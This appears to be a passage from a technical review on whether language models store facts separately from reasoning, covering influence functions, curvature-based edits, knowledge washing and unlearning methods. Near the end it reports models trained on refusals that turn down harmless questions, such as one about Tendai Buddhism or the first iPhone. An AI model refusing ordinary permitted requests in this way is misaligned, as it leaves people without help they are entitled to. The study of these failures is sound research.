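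The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that quantity fastest. Training on x moves the weights along −∇L, which makes x easier to predict. If the same movement makes the answer more probable, the score is usually positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the effect of x in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. With N documents in the training set, leaving x out changes f by about −1/N times the score.

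This is the comparison between an original model and a reference model, for a forget set of one document. The formula replaces the retraining with a rough estimate. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use approximations, of which EK-FAC is among the most accurate. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rarely happens with neural networks.

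### Facts and procedures in two Cohere models

The idea that language models learn facts and reasoning from different documents owes much to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the data on which both had trained. They used EK-FAC to rank these documents by their influence on each model's replies to 80 questions. Forty asked for facts, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain. The other forty needed simple mathematics. The smaller model was given two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and slopes of lines, while the larger was given slopes and linear equations. They used only types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time, and they measured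 influence on the whole reply, including the steps.

They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The figure for the larger model was probably lower because its questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found an answer twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one.

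Part of this contrast arises because the sample contained few complete solutions to these particular problems. A wider search allows a fairer comparison, and for the smaller model it still shows a real difference, though not as large as in the headline figures. The search found 73 documents with the answer to a factual question, and 35 of them (about 48%) were in the top 0.02% of the ranking. It also found 43 documents with one step of a mathematical answer, such as 5 + 4 = 9, and nine of them (about 21%) ranked that high.

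Documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One contained a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x.

Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. Across all 5 million documents, influence scores in the smaller model had an average correlation of 0.32 between pairs of slope questions, compared with 0.06 between pairs of factual questions. A page of exercises on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A list of trivia that included the height of Everest and the largest ocean was in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions, one of which asked about the largest ocean.

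If these estimates are right, deleting the few documents behind one fact should barely affect a model's reasoning. Deleting one page of worked sums should also have little effect, but deleting all such pages could weaken its reasoning a lot. The amount of reasoning lost would then depend more on the kind of text in the forget set than on the number of facts in it.

Deleting a whole source is riskier than deleting single documents. One collection of mathematics and trivia supplied 27 times its expected share of the top 50 documents for factual questions in the smaller model, and 24 times its expected share for mathematical questions. Removing the entire collection might make the model lose both facts and procedures.

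Code was also over-represented among the top documents for the mathematical questions. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied 50 times its expected share of the top 50 documents for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger. But code was just as prominent among the documents that made the replies less likely, and among the top documents for control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning. These counts show that code strongly affects such replies, but they don't show that a model needs code to reason.

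### Procedure or format?

Two slope questions share a layout as well as a method, so a document could help with both by teaching the model how to lay out an answer. Ruis and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the slope of a line and then asked for it. The scores for one of these prompts had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions, so the question's topic and wording can't explain the pattern.

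Layout explains some of the correlation. Two questions with the same method and the same answer, −22, had a correlation of 0.55, lower than other pairs, apparently because one reply had fewer line breaks. For linear equations, only 34 of the 190 possible pairs of questions had a higher correlation than the best match with an unrelated question. The researchers attributed the correlations mainly to superficial features, so the evidence for a shared procedure is poor. The evidence is good for slopes in the same model, where 138 of 190 pairs passed the same test.

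*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and a choice of four letters, and compared the gradients that the examples produced. The similarity was about 0.4 between different tasks in the same kind of format, but about zero between versions of the same task in different kinds of format. The study used fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, with no Hessian, and it treats the influence of pretraining documents as a separate matter. Still, researchers now have to rule out the effect of format before they read a high correlation as a sign of shared reasoning.

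### From single documents to whole groups

Ruis and colleagues checked that their influence scores predict actual drops in accuracy, though only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, many of which required counting or subtraction. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and repeated the fine-tuning, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. Running the same check on a model's original training would have required too much computation.

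Influence estimates may be much less reliable over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method, which traces influence back through the actual training steps, on models small enough to retrain. The predicted and observed effects of removing data had rank correlations of at least 0.86 over stretches of 100 steps, but only about 0.2 over a full run of about 30,000 steps.

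Deletion requests also tend to cover many documents, whereas the formula deals with one. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that adding up documents' scores does not give their effect as a group. They cite an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic by dropping the documents that most influenced its toxic output. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while dropping 50% reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

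A developer also can't reuse one model's ranking for another. On the 36 questions that both Cohere models answered, the two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.02. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the random seed or other training settings, but the patterns for whole types of text stayed much the same. Predictions about a type of text are therefore more reliable than predictions about a single document.

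Another possible explanation of the Cohere results is that the models rely on rare documents with worked answers, which the small sample of 5 million documents happened to miss. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the models would then have learned from rare texts how to subtract and multiply small numbers.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) supports the broad contrast with a different method. The study counted how often phrases from a question and its answer occurred together in the training data of the Pythia models, and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave. The match was closest for trivia questions, the only task where it became closer as models grew. The evidence on reasoning is thin, because these models solved fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems.

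Ruis and colleagues found shared influence only within one type of problem, so their results can't show whether deleting mathematics would harm programming. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, found signs that it might. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on both mathematics and code and calculated the influence of each example. Examples helped most with their own subject, but some mathematics examples also helped with code, and some code examples helped with mathematics. Harder mathematics problems had more influence on both skills.

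Kou and colleagues then fine-tuned another model on data with harder mathematics and easier code. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on a mathematics competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark. This is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics to programming, because the programming gain is small and the researchers changed both kinds of data at once. If the transfer is real, a forget set of mathematical reasoning traces could also have taught a model some of its programming ability.

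### Retraining without the documents

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the assumption that a fact depends on a few documents. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained a second one after removing every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact the first had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts was 20.5% for the first model and still 17.3% for the second.

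That small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The second model failed on 261 facts, about 40% of those the first model had known, but it gained others. For instance, once Warsaw was removed, the model no longer chose it by mistake when asked for the Czech capital. Some of the changes may be chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. The second model still answered correctly on about 60% of the facts the first had known, although the researchers had deleted nearly every sentence that stated them. Either the filter missed some wordings or the model could guess the answers from related text.

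The influence scores fit this result. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% named only one of its two parts and 19% named both. A sentence can make "Paris" a more likely answer without saying what Paris is the capital of. This may also explain why influence functions are poor at finding statements of a fact. In a test from *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, the first 50 results of a keyword search included 78% of the texts supporting a fact, compared with 13% for EK-FAC with the same model. Keyword search is therefore the better first step for a developer who wants to find every text that states a fact.

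Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model could partly make up for missing statements of a fact, but not for missing examples of a grammar rule. Words such as "any" and "anymore" usually need a negative, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct English and "I'm playing anymore" is not. When the researchers removed sentences showing this pattern from the training data, the model's accuracy at choosing the correct version fell from 86% to 54%, about what guessing would give.

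Lee and colleagues came closer to deleting a class of worked procedures. They trained a model with 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included worked examples with numbered steps, similar calculations in prose and in code, and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, which no training problem did. After training on all the data, the model solved all 200. The researchers then went back to an earlier point in training, when the model solved only 17, and continued from there without one type of text or, for comparison, without the same amount of text chosen at random.

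| Text withheld | Test problems solved, out of 200 (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Prose | 144 |

The zero probably overstates how much the model learned from worked procedures. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so withholding them also deprived the model of practice in setting out its answers. The prose and the code also contained procedures, and withholding either made little difference. The experiment also withheld data while the model was still learning the skill, so it shows what a reference model would lack, not what unlearning would do to a model that is already trained.

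The loss from withholding isolated facts is easier to interpret. A model that is unsure of 88 × 2 will fail at problems that need it as a step, however well it knows the procedure. Deleting facts can therefore impair reasoning that uses them, even if the model learned the facts and the reasoning from different documents.

Code had a larger effect earlier in training. Lee and colleagues trained one smaller model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained arithmetic, and then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic data. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Removing code from a model's early training could therefore weaken a skill that the model learns later from other documents, and an audit of the arithmetic data alone would not reveal this.

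## Are facts and reasoning stored in separable parts of a model?

A model can learn facts and procedures from different documents and still store both in the same weights. Some researchers want to separate the two afterwards. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks AI agents might do better with less memory. He wants ways to remove some of their knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, have made the most detailed attempt so far to find out whether a model has such a core.

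### Loss curvature and memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised text by measuring how sensitive a model's loss is to changes in its weights. Suppose someone changes many weights at once in fixed proportions, which moves the model a distance t in one direction through the space of all possible weights. After training, the loss has little slope left, so for a small t it rises by roughly

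½ × c × t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If c is large, a small change does a lot of harm. If c is close to zero, the direction is flat, and the model can move along it with almost no effect on the loss.

Earlier researchers found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved. The model relies on precise values of certain weights to reproduce the passage, and a slight change to them breaks the recall. But when the loss is averaged over many passages, memorised text is found in directions of low curvature.

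Merullo and colleagues expected that removing flat directions, meaning those with low average curvature, would remove memorised passages and leave widely used mechanisms alone. An example with invented numbers shows why. If each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, and the curvature in that direction is 50 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, the average is 0.05. A direction that the model uses for every passage, perhaps to make verbs agree with their subjects, might have a curvature of only 2 each time, so its average is also 2. The memorised direction is 25 times as curved as the shared one for its own passage, but one-fortieth as curved on average.

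### How the edit works

The full table of curvatures for a weight matrix with p rows and q columns has (pq)² entries, which is a trillion for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. K-FAC, a simpler relative of the EK-FAC method that researchers use for influence scores, replaces it with two small tables:

A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ, curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output, and ⊗ means multiplying each entry of one table by the whole of the other. For the same matrix, the two tables have two million entries in total. The approximation assumes that inputs and gradients are unrelated, which is not quite true. Merullo and colleagues filled in the tables by running about 20 million tokens of training text through the model.

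The next step is to break each table into its eigenvectors, the independent patterns that make it up, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Pairing an output pattern uᵢ from G with an input pattern vⱼ from A gives one component of the weight matrix. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ, and the amount of it in the matrix W is

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The weighted sum of all the components equals W. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total, set the rest to zero, and rebuilt the matrix. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, they applied this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, and left the other 29 layers unchanged.

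The method needs no forget set, although the researchers used some known memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a rival method that trains on a forget set, cut recitation of the training passages to 6.0% but of the quotations only to 60.0%.

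A cruder edit, based on the singular value decomposition of the weight matrices, worked nearly as well, reducing the two rates to 3.0% and 17.5%. This decomposition ignores the loss, so success at stopping recitation is weak evidence that curvature in particular distinguishes memorised text.

An experiment with images provides better evidence. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the pictures had random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. The classifier gave 81.6% of these pictures their memorised label before the curvature edit and 3.5% after it. The edit also raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%, while the cruder edit raised it to 58.9%. The classifier had evidently learned a general way to recognise such pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

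Even so, the two kinds of content overlap a good deal in the language model. In the feed-forward part of layer 22, memorised and ordinary text both activated the flattest half of the input patterns and the most curved tenth, but memorised text activated the flattest half about 23% more strongly, and ordinary text activated the most curved tenth about 26% more strongly.

### What the edited model could still do

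| Type of test | Share of original score kept | Example (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a relevant article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% → 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

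TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gives the clearest comparison between recalling facts and using them. The edited model's score fell by 13 percentage points when it had to answer from memory, but by only 4 when it had the relevant Wikipedia page, so it could still use most of the facts it no longer recalled.

The logic scores are harder to interpret. The gain on true-or-false expressions is only 12 more right answers out of 250, which may be chance. On some other logic tasks, OLMo-2 7B scored so close to chance before the edit that its score could not fall much. For example, when it had to track three objects through a series of swaps, it scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after, while guessing would give 33%. Puzzles about who is lying are better evidence because the model started well above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after.

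The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The ranking of relations by how common they are is approximate, because it comes from an older OLMo model with different training data. Still, averaging curvature across texts would produce this pattern, since a direction that helps with a frequently mentioned fact matters for many texts and so counts as curved. The edit therefore separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. Models tend to use general reasoning more often than any particular fact, but the edit could also remove a skill that few texts require.

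### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

In one problem from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculates 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then adds the three numbers to get 260. The edited model writes the same steps and gets both multiplications right, but gives 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

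Some replies differed more from the original, but the other scores also suggest that calculation suffered most. The model's score fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects in a list. On university-level exam questions, it fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may either memorise individual sums or calculate them with precise machinery that few texts need, but they cannot tell which. Work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, favours calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that this model reuses one addition mechanism for different tasks. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls this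 mechanism a general-purpose addition module. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise found that sums in symbols, words and computer code all depend on a small set of neurons in late feed-forward layers. Such a mechanism works for any sum, but most text contains no sums, so its average curvature could still be low. Removing memorised facts may therefore also remove arithmetic, even if the arithmetic is not memorised.

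Arithmetic may also be easy to break with any kind of damage to a model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models began to fail at elementary sums when whole layers were removed. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing almost any group of components brought the GSM8K score to zero, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%.

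Fragility can't fully explain OLMo's losses, though. BalancedSubnet harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 77.9% on PopQA after BalancedSubnet, compared with 44.7% and 59.8% after the curvature edit. Removing flat directions was especially harmful to arithmetic and factual recall. The choice of layers may have contributed, since the curvature edit changed late feed-forward layers, where the shared arithmetic neurons were found in other models.

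### Tests on other models

Merullo and colleagues also edited the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, cutting its recitation of training passages from 98.5% to 2.8%. Nobody seems to have repeated their full comparison of facts, logic and mathematics on a much larger model. Goodfire leaves open how the edit would affect advanced mathematics, which depends more on reasoning than on arithmetic, in more capable models.

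The closest independent test used much smaller networks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the curvature of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in its first layer, it classified ordinary pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off separated performance on ordinary pictures from performance on noise images.

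The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the curved directions across the whole network favoured correct labels when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures. When they included the wrong labels, the separation broke down. This may matter for arithmetic, because measuring curvature on text with more sums could rank the directions used for arithmetic higher.

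Bernstein and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the method sacrifices weak but useful patterns. They analyse a simple linear model with r informative features and d features of pure noise, each with a variance of 1, trained on n examples. An informative feature gets mixed up with the noise if its own variance is below

1 + √(d ÷ (n − r))

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.3 would be removed along with the noise, much as rare facts and arithmetic seem to have been in OLMo.

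Other researchers use curvature to protect abilities instead of removing memories. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts changes to flat directions, those that barely affect the abilities a developer wants to keep. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies the same restriction to both learning and unlearning, and reports that on TOFU and MUSE its models kept other knowledge about as well as a retrained reference model. These results support using curvature to judge which changes are safe, but they don't show that it separates facts from reasoning, because which directions are flat depends on the data the developer chooses to preserve.

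### Deleting a long list of facts

The curvature edit cannot target particular facts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, began with a list of facts and tried to delete as many as possible while leaving reasoning alone. Their method, LAW, treats a feed-forward weight matrix as a lookup table that takes in a key and returns a value. For the sentence "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI", the key is the model's hidden representation at the word "by", and the value helps it to produce "OpenAI". If K_w holds the keys of the unwanted facts and K holds all the keys, LAW looks for a change Δ to the matrix that will

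maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² while keeping ‖ΔK‖² ÷ ‖K‖² ≤ β

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table. ΔK_w is the change in what the matrix returns for the unwanted facts, and LAW makes it as large as possible. ΔK is the change for everything, and β limits it. Nobody can list every key in a trained model, but the limit requires only a summary of them, KKᵀ, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia texts.

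The search for Δ works badly from a random start, so Wang and colleagues began with the solution from MEMIT, an existing editing method, which they had set to replace each answer with an end-of-text marker. They allowed 10% more overall disturbance than MEMIT had caused. They changed several layers one at a time, and before changing each one, they checked which facts the model could still produce.

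The largest list had 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, such as where a politician lived. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, could state only 26,896 of them, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, could state 40,182, so LAW deleted far fewer facts than the list contained. After the deletion, GPT2-XL could still state 19% of the facts it had stated before, and GPT-J 14%. On three tests the researchers used to measure reasoning, GPT2-XL's average score fell from 51% to 48%.

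| GPT-J | Before LAW | After LAW |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it originally knew | 100% | 13.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible next sentence) | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.3% | 59.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 4.3% | 3.8% |

These are modest losses for so many deletions, especially since Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based methods wrecked both models on the same list. But the tests poorly fit the researchers' definition of reasoning, which is the ability to do tasks that need no prior knowledge of a subject, such as mathematics and questions about a supplied text. ARC-Easy asks about school science, which does need prior knowledge. LAMBADA and HellaSwag mostly test whether a model can follow a passage and continue it sensibly. GSM8K fits the definition best, but these models could solve hardly any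 of its problems before the deletions, so the drop from 4.3% to 3.8% doesn't show whether arithmetic survived.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues ran LAW on GPT2-XL with a different list of facts and three values of β, the limit on disturbance. With β at 0.1, the model kept 43% of the facts and averaged 50.6% on the reasoning tests. With β at 0.2, it kept 13% and averaged 48.3%, and with β at 0.5, it kept 2% and averaged 38.5%. Deleting the last few facts lowered the reasoning average far more than deleting the first half. If facts were stored in their own weights, a good method could delete all of them without harming reasoning. LAW may be an imperfect way to find those weights, but Wang and colleagues think that some parts of the feed-forward layers serve facts, some serve reasoning, and some serve both.

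The researchers did not retrain the models to see whether the facts came back, so LAW may have suppressed some of them without removing them. They also tried to adapt MEMIT to the newer Llama-2-7B, but the success score was at most 0.75, compared with at least 0.96 on the older models, so they left Llama-2-7B out of the study.

### Can forgetting improve reasoning?

In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) propose that facts take up capacity that a model could use for logic, and that removing them might leave a "pure neural logic core". They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using 15 facts about which country a city is in.

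The training pushed the model to stop a probe from identifying the facts from its hidden representation at layer 20. It also penalised the model for naming the right country unaided, rewarded it for doing so when the prompt supplied the answer, and trained it to keep its output close to that of the original model. Afterwards the model named none of the countries from memory and all of them when the prompt supplied the answer. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance level (one in 15).

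Peng and colleagues trained a control model only to use supplied text, and it still recalled 95% of the facts. The extra pressures therefore caused the forgetting, at least as measured by recall and a simple probe at one layer. Peng and colleagues say the facts may survive in other layers or in a form the probe cannot detect.

The evidence about reasoning is much more limited. Peng and colleagues report no accuracy on GSM8K for any model, only replies to two of its problems, in which the retrained model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1". These replies show a change of layout but do not show better reasoning, because the original model solved both problems and explained its steps without the headings, while the retrained model's printed replies break off before a final answer.

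The controls can't establish a cause either. Peng and colleagues describe a third comparison group, trained only to make the facts less likely, but report no results for it. They acknowledge that the term keeping the model close to its original output might have made its replies wordier. The proposed explanation, that deleting facts frees room for logic, is also implausible at this scale, because 15 facts take up a negligible part of the model's half a billion weights.

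Their mathematical argument supports a more modest claim, that forgetting need not do much harm. A small training step of size η that changes factual recall changes the loss on reasoning by at most about

η × δ × ‖gradient for facts‖ × ‖gradient for reasoning‖

where δ is the size of the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they are at right angles, δ is zero, and to a first approximation the step does not affect reasoning. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.11, but between recalling facts and answering from supplied text. They did not measure it for mathematics. The bound also covers one small step of a simplified procedure, whereas the real training made 50 passes through the data with several other pressures at work.

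### What counts as reasoning

The experiments on OLMo and the GPT models support the view that facts and reasoning are partly separable. A developer can remove many facts with moderate damage to other abilities, but the damage grows as the removal becomes more thorough. *Digital Metabolism* provides almost no further evidence for an independent core of logic.

How separable facts and reasoning look depends largely on which abilities count as reasoning. Wang and colleagues include mathematics, and by that standard the curvature edit failed, because OLMo's mathematics scores fell at least as far as its recall of facts. If reasoning means choosing the right steps and ordering them, the sheep problem suggests that OLMo could still reason and had lost only the ability to carry out the last step. That distinction matters less to a user who needs the right total, unless the model can use a calculator.

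Formal logic may also be separable from other abilities. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) studied how models, including Qwen3-8B, judge whether a syllogism is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its two premises. The judgements depended on a small part of the models' hidden representations. Removing that part impaired the judgements but left predictions of ordinary text largely intact, while keeping only that part preserved the judgements but disrupted much else. The study altered representations as the models ran, not their weights, so it does not show where logic is stored. It does show that fluent text after a deletion is poor evidence that a model can still reason logically, and that a good score in logic is poor evidence that it can still add.

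## Does deleting facts from a trained model damage its general reasoning?

The curvature edit and LAW were attempts to remove facts while sparing reasoning. Standard unlearning methods usually protect a retain set of ordinary text but do nothing specific to preserve reasoning. How much reasoning survives varies widely between methods.

### Ordinary chat models

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, made a chat model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 0.2% of them after plain gradient ascent, 3.9% after gradient ascent with a retain term, 44.1% after negative preference optimisation (NPO) and 47.1% after representation misdirection (RMU). The first two scores are clearly a collapse, even though the forget set contained biographies and no mathematics. Liao and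 colleagues give no score for the model before unlearning, so NPO and RMU may also have done some damage.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, varied just as widely. After unlearning text on hazardous biology, the chat model Zephyr-7B scored 57.1% with RMU, 26.9% with gradient ascent and 23.2% with NPO. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the model answered a question about a virus protein and a question about the founding of Israel with the same string of slashes and asterisks. NPO had left much of the mathematical ability intact in the experiment with authors, so knowing the method is not enough to predict the damage.

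Gentler updates can leave general reasoning scores almost unchanged. Liao and colleagues used a DeepSeek reasoning model to grade the logic of another model's answers to general-knowledge questions from 0 to 10. The tested model scored 8.5 at first. After it was trained to forget two authors, it scored 0.01 with plain gradient ascent and 8.2 with a version that makes smaller updates for words to which the model already assigns low probability.

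### How a stable average can hide a loss

A model can answer most MMLU questions in one step, but a competition math problem may need fifty. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution. The model then solves a fifty-step problem with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. If unlearning lowers the reliability of each step to 97%, that probability falls to about 22%. The same change would lower the score on a one-step test by only two points, which would look minor. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so the example exaggerates the effect, but long problems are still a more sensitive test of damage to reasoning.

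An average also doesn't show how a loss is distributed across subjects. A two-point drop in the average over 57 subjects could mean that every subject fell by two points, or that three fell by 38 and the rest stayed the same.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind such side effects with activation patching. In this technique, a researcher runs the original and the unlearned model on the same question, copies the activations of one component from the original into the unlearned model, and checks whether the lost answer comes back. If it does, unlearning had its effect at least partly through that component. What a feed-forward layer adds to the model's hidden representation is a weighted sum,

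output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the vectors v are stored in the weights and the coefficients m depend on the input. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning worked mainly by changing the coefficients near the end of the model. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the model no longer retrieved it in the usual way. Since every prompt passes through the same layers, the change also affected unrelated knowledge and abilities.

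### Training a model to reason about refusals

Gradient ascent puts no new answer in place of the old one. Liao and colleagues' own method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), does supply one. For each item in the forget set, DeepSeek's model writes a chain of thought about why the question is off limits, followed by a polite refusal. The chat model then trains on both:

loss = loss on reasoned refusals + 0.1 × (gradient ascent on forget set + ordinary training on retain set)

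After forgetting the ten authors, the TRU model solved 42.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 3.9% for the model trained on the bracketed part alone. Both models were trained to forget the same authors, so the lost facts cannot explain the gap. The refusals may have made training more stable, or the smaller weight on gradient ascent may have helped.

When the researchers left out the chain of thought and trained on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything. It refused to explain what a term means in Tendai Buddhism, on the grounds that the text contained sensitive biological information. The full method is also sensitive to how the developer words the forbidden subject. When the wording was "personal information" instead of "author profile", the model refused to answer a question about when the first iPhone came out.

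By conventional measures, TRU does not beat RMU. Zephyr-7B answered about 33% of the hazardous biology questions correctly after TRU and 31% after RMU, but it scored 45.8% on MMLU after TRU and 57.1% after RMU. TRU is far ahead only on scores for clear, well-explained refusals, which it trains the model to give. Those scores held up when the researchers retrained the model on 15 forgotten examples, but a model can keep refusing while the knowledge remains in its weights.

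### Forgotten facts in the reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A fact that no longer appears in the answer can still appear in the trace.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two such models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Both had learned to reason from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The researchers used biology articles as the forget set and tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The share of correct final answers fell from 62% for the Llama and 76% for the Qwen to 31% for both, not far above guessing.

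The researchers then used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the traces for leaks. They counted a trace as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. By this standard, 19.7% of the Llama model's traces and 31.2% of the Qwen model's still leaked. In one leaking trace, the model identified option C as correct and explained why, then gave A as its final answer.

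When Wang and colleagues tried to stop the model from thinking by forcing it to begin with an empty reasoning trace, it often reasoned in the reply instead, and the leaks fell only to 18.9% and 27.5%. Penalizing words such as "wait" and "however", which reasoning models use when they reconsider, did no better and lowered the models' mathematics scores.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a benchmark for this problem by adding reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about invented authors. To make the traces realistic, they had GPT-4o rewrite each question to fit a real author, collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about that author, and had GPT-4o write a similar trace for the invented one. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on these traces and tried to make it forget. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for answers and traces. For traces, they compared each original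 step with the most similar step in the new trace, because a model may keep its reasoning steps but reorder them.

| Method (authors to forget) | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on answers only (10) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Gradient ascent on traces only (10) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| "I don't know" as the answer, trace untouched (2) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
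| Trace rewritten to end in uncertainty (2) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

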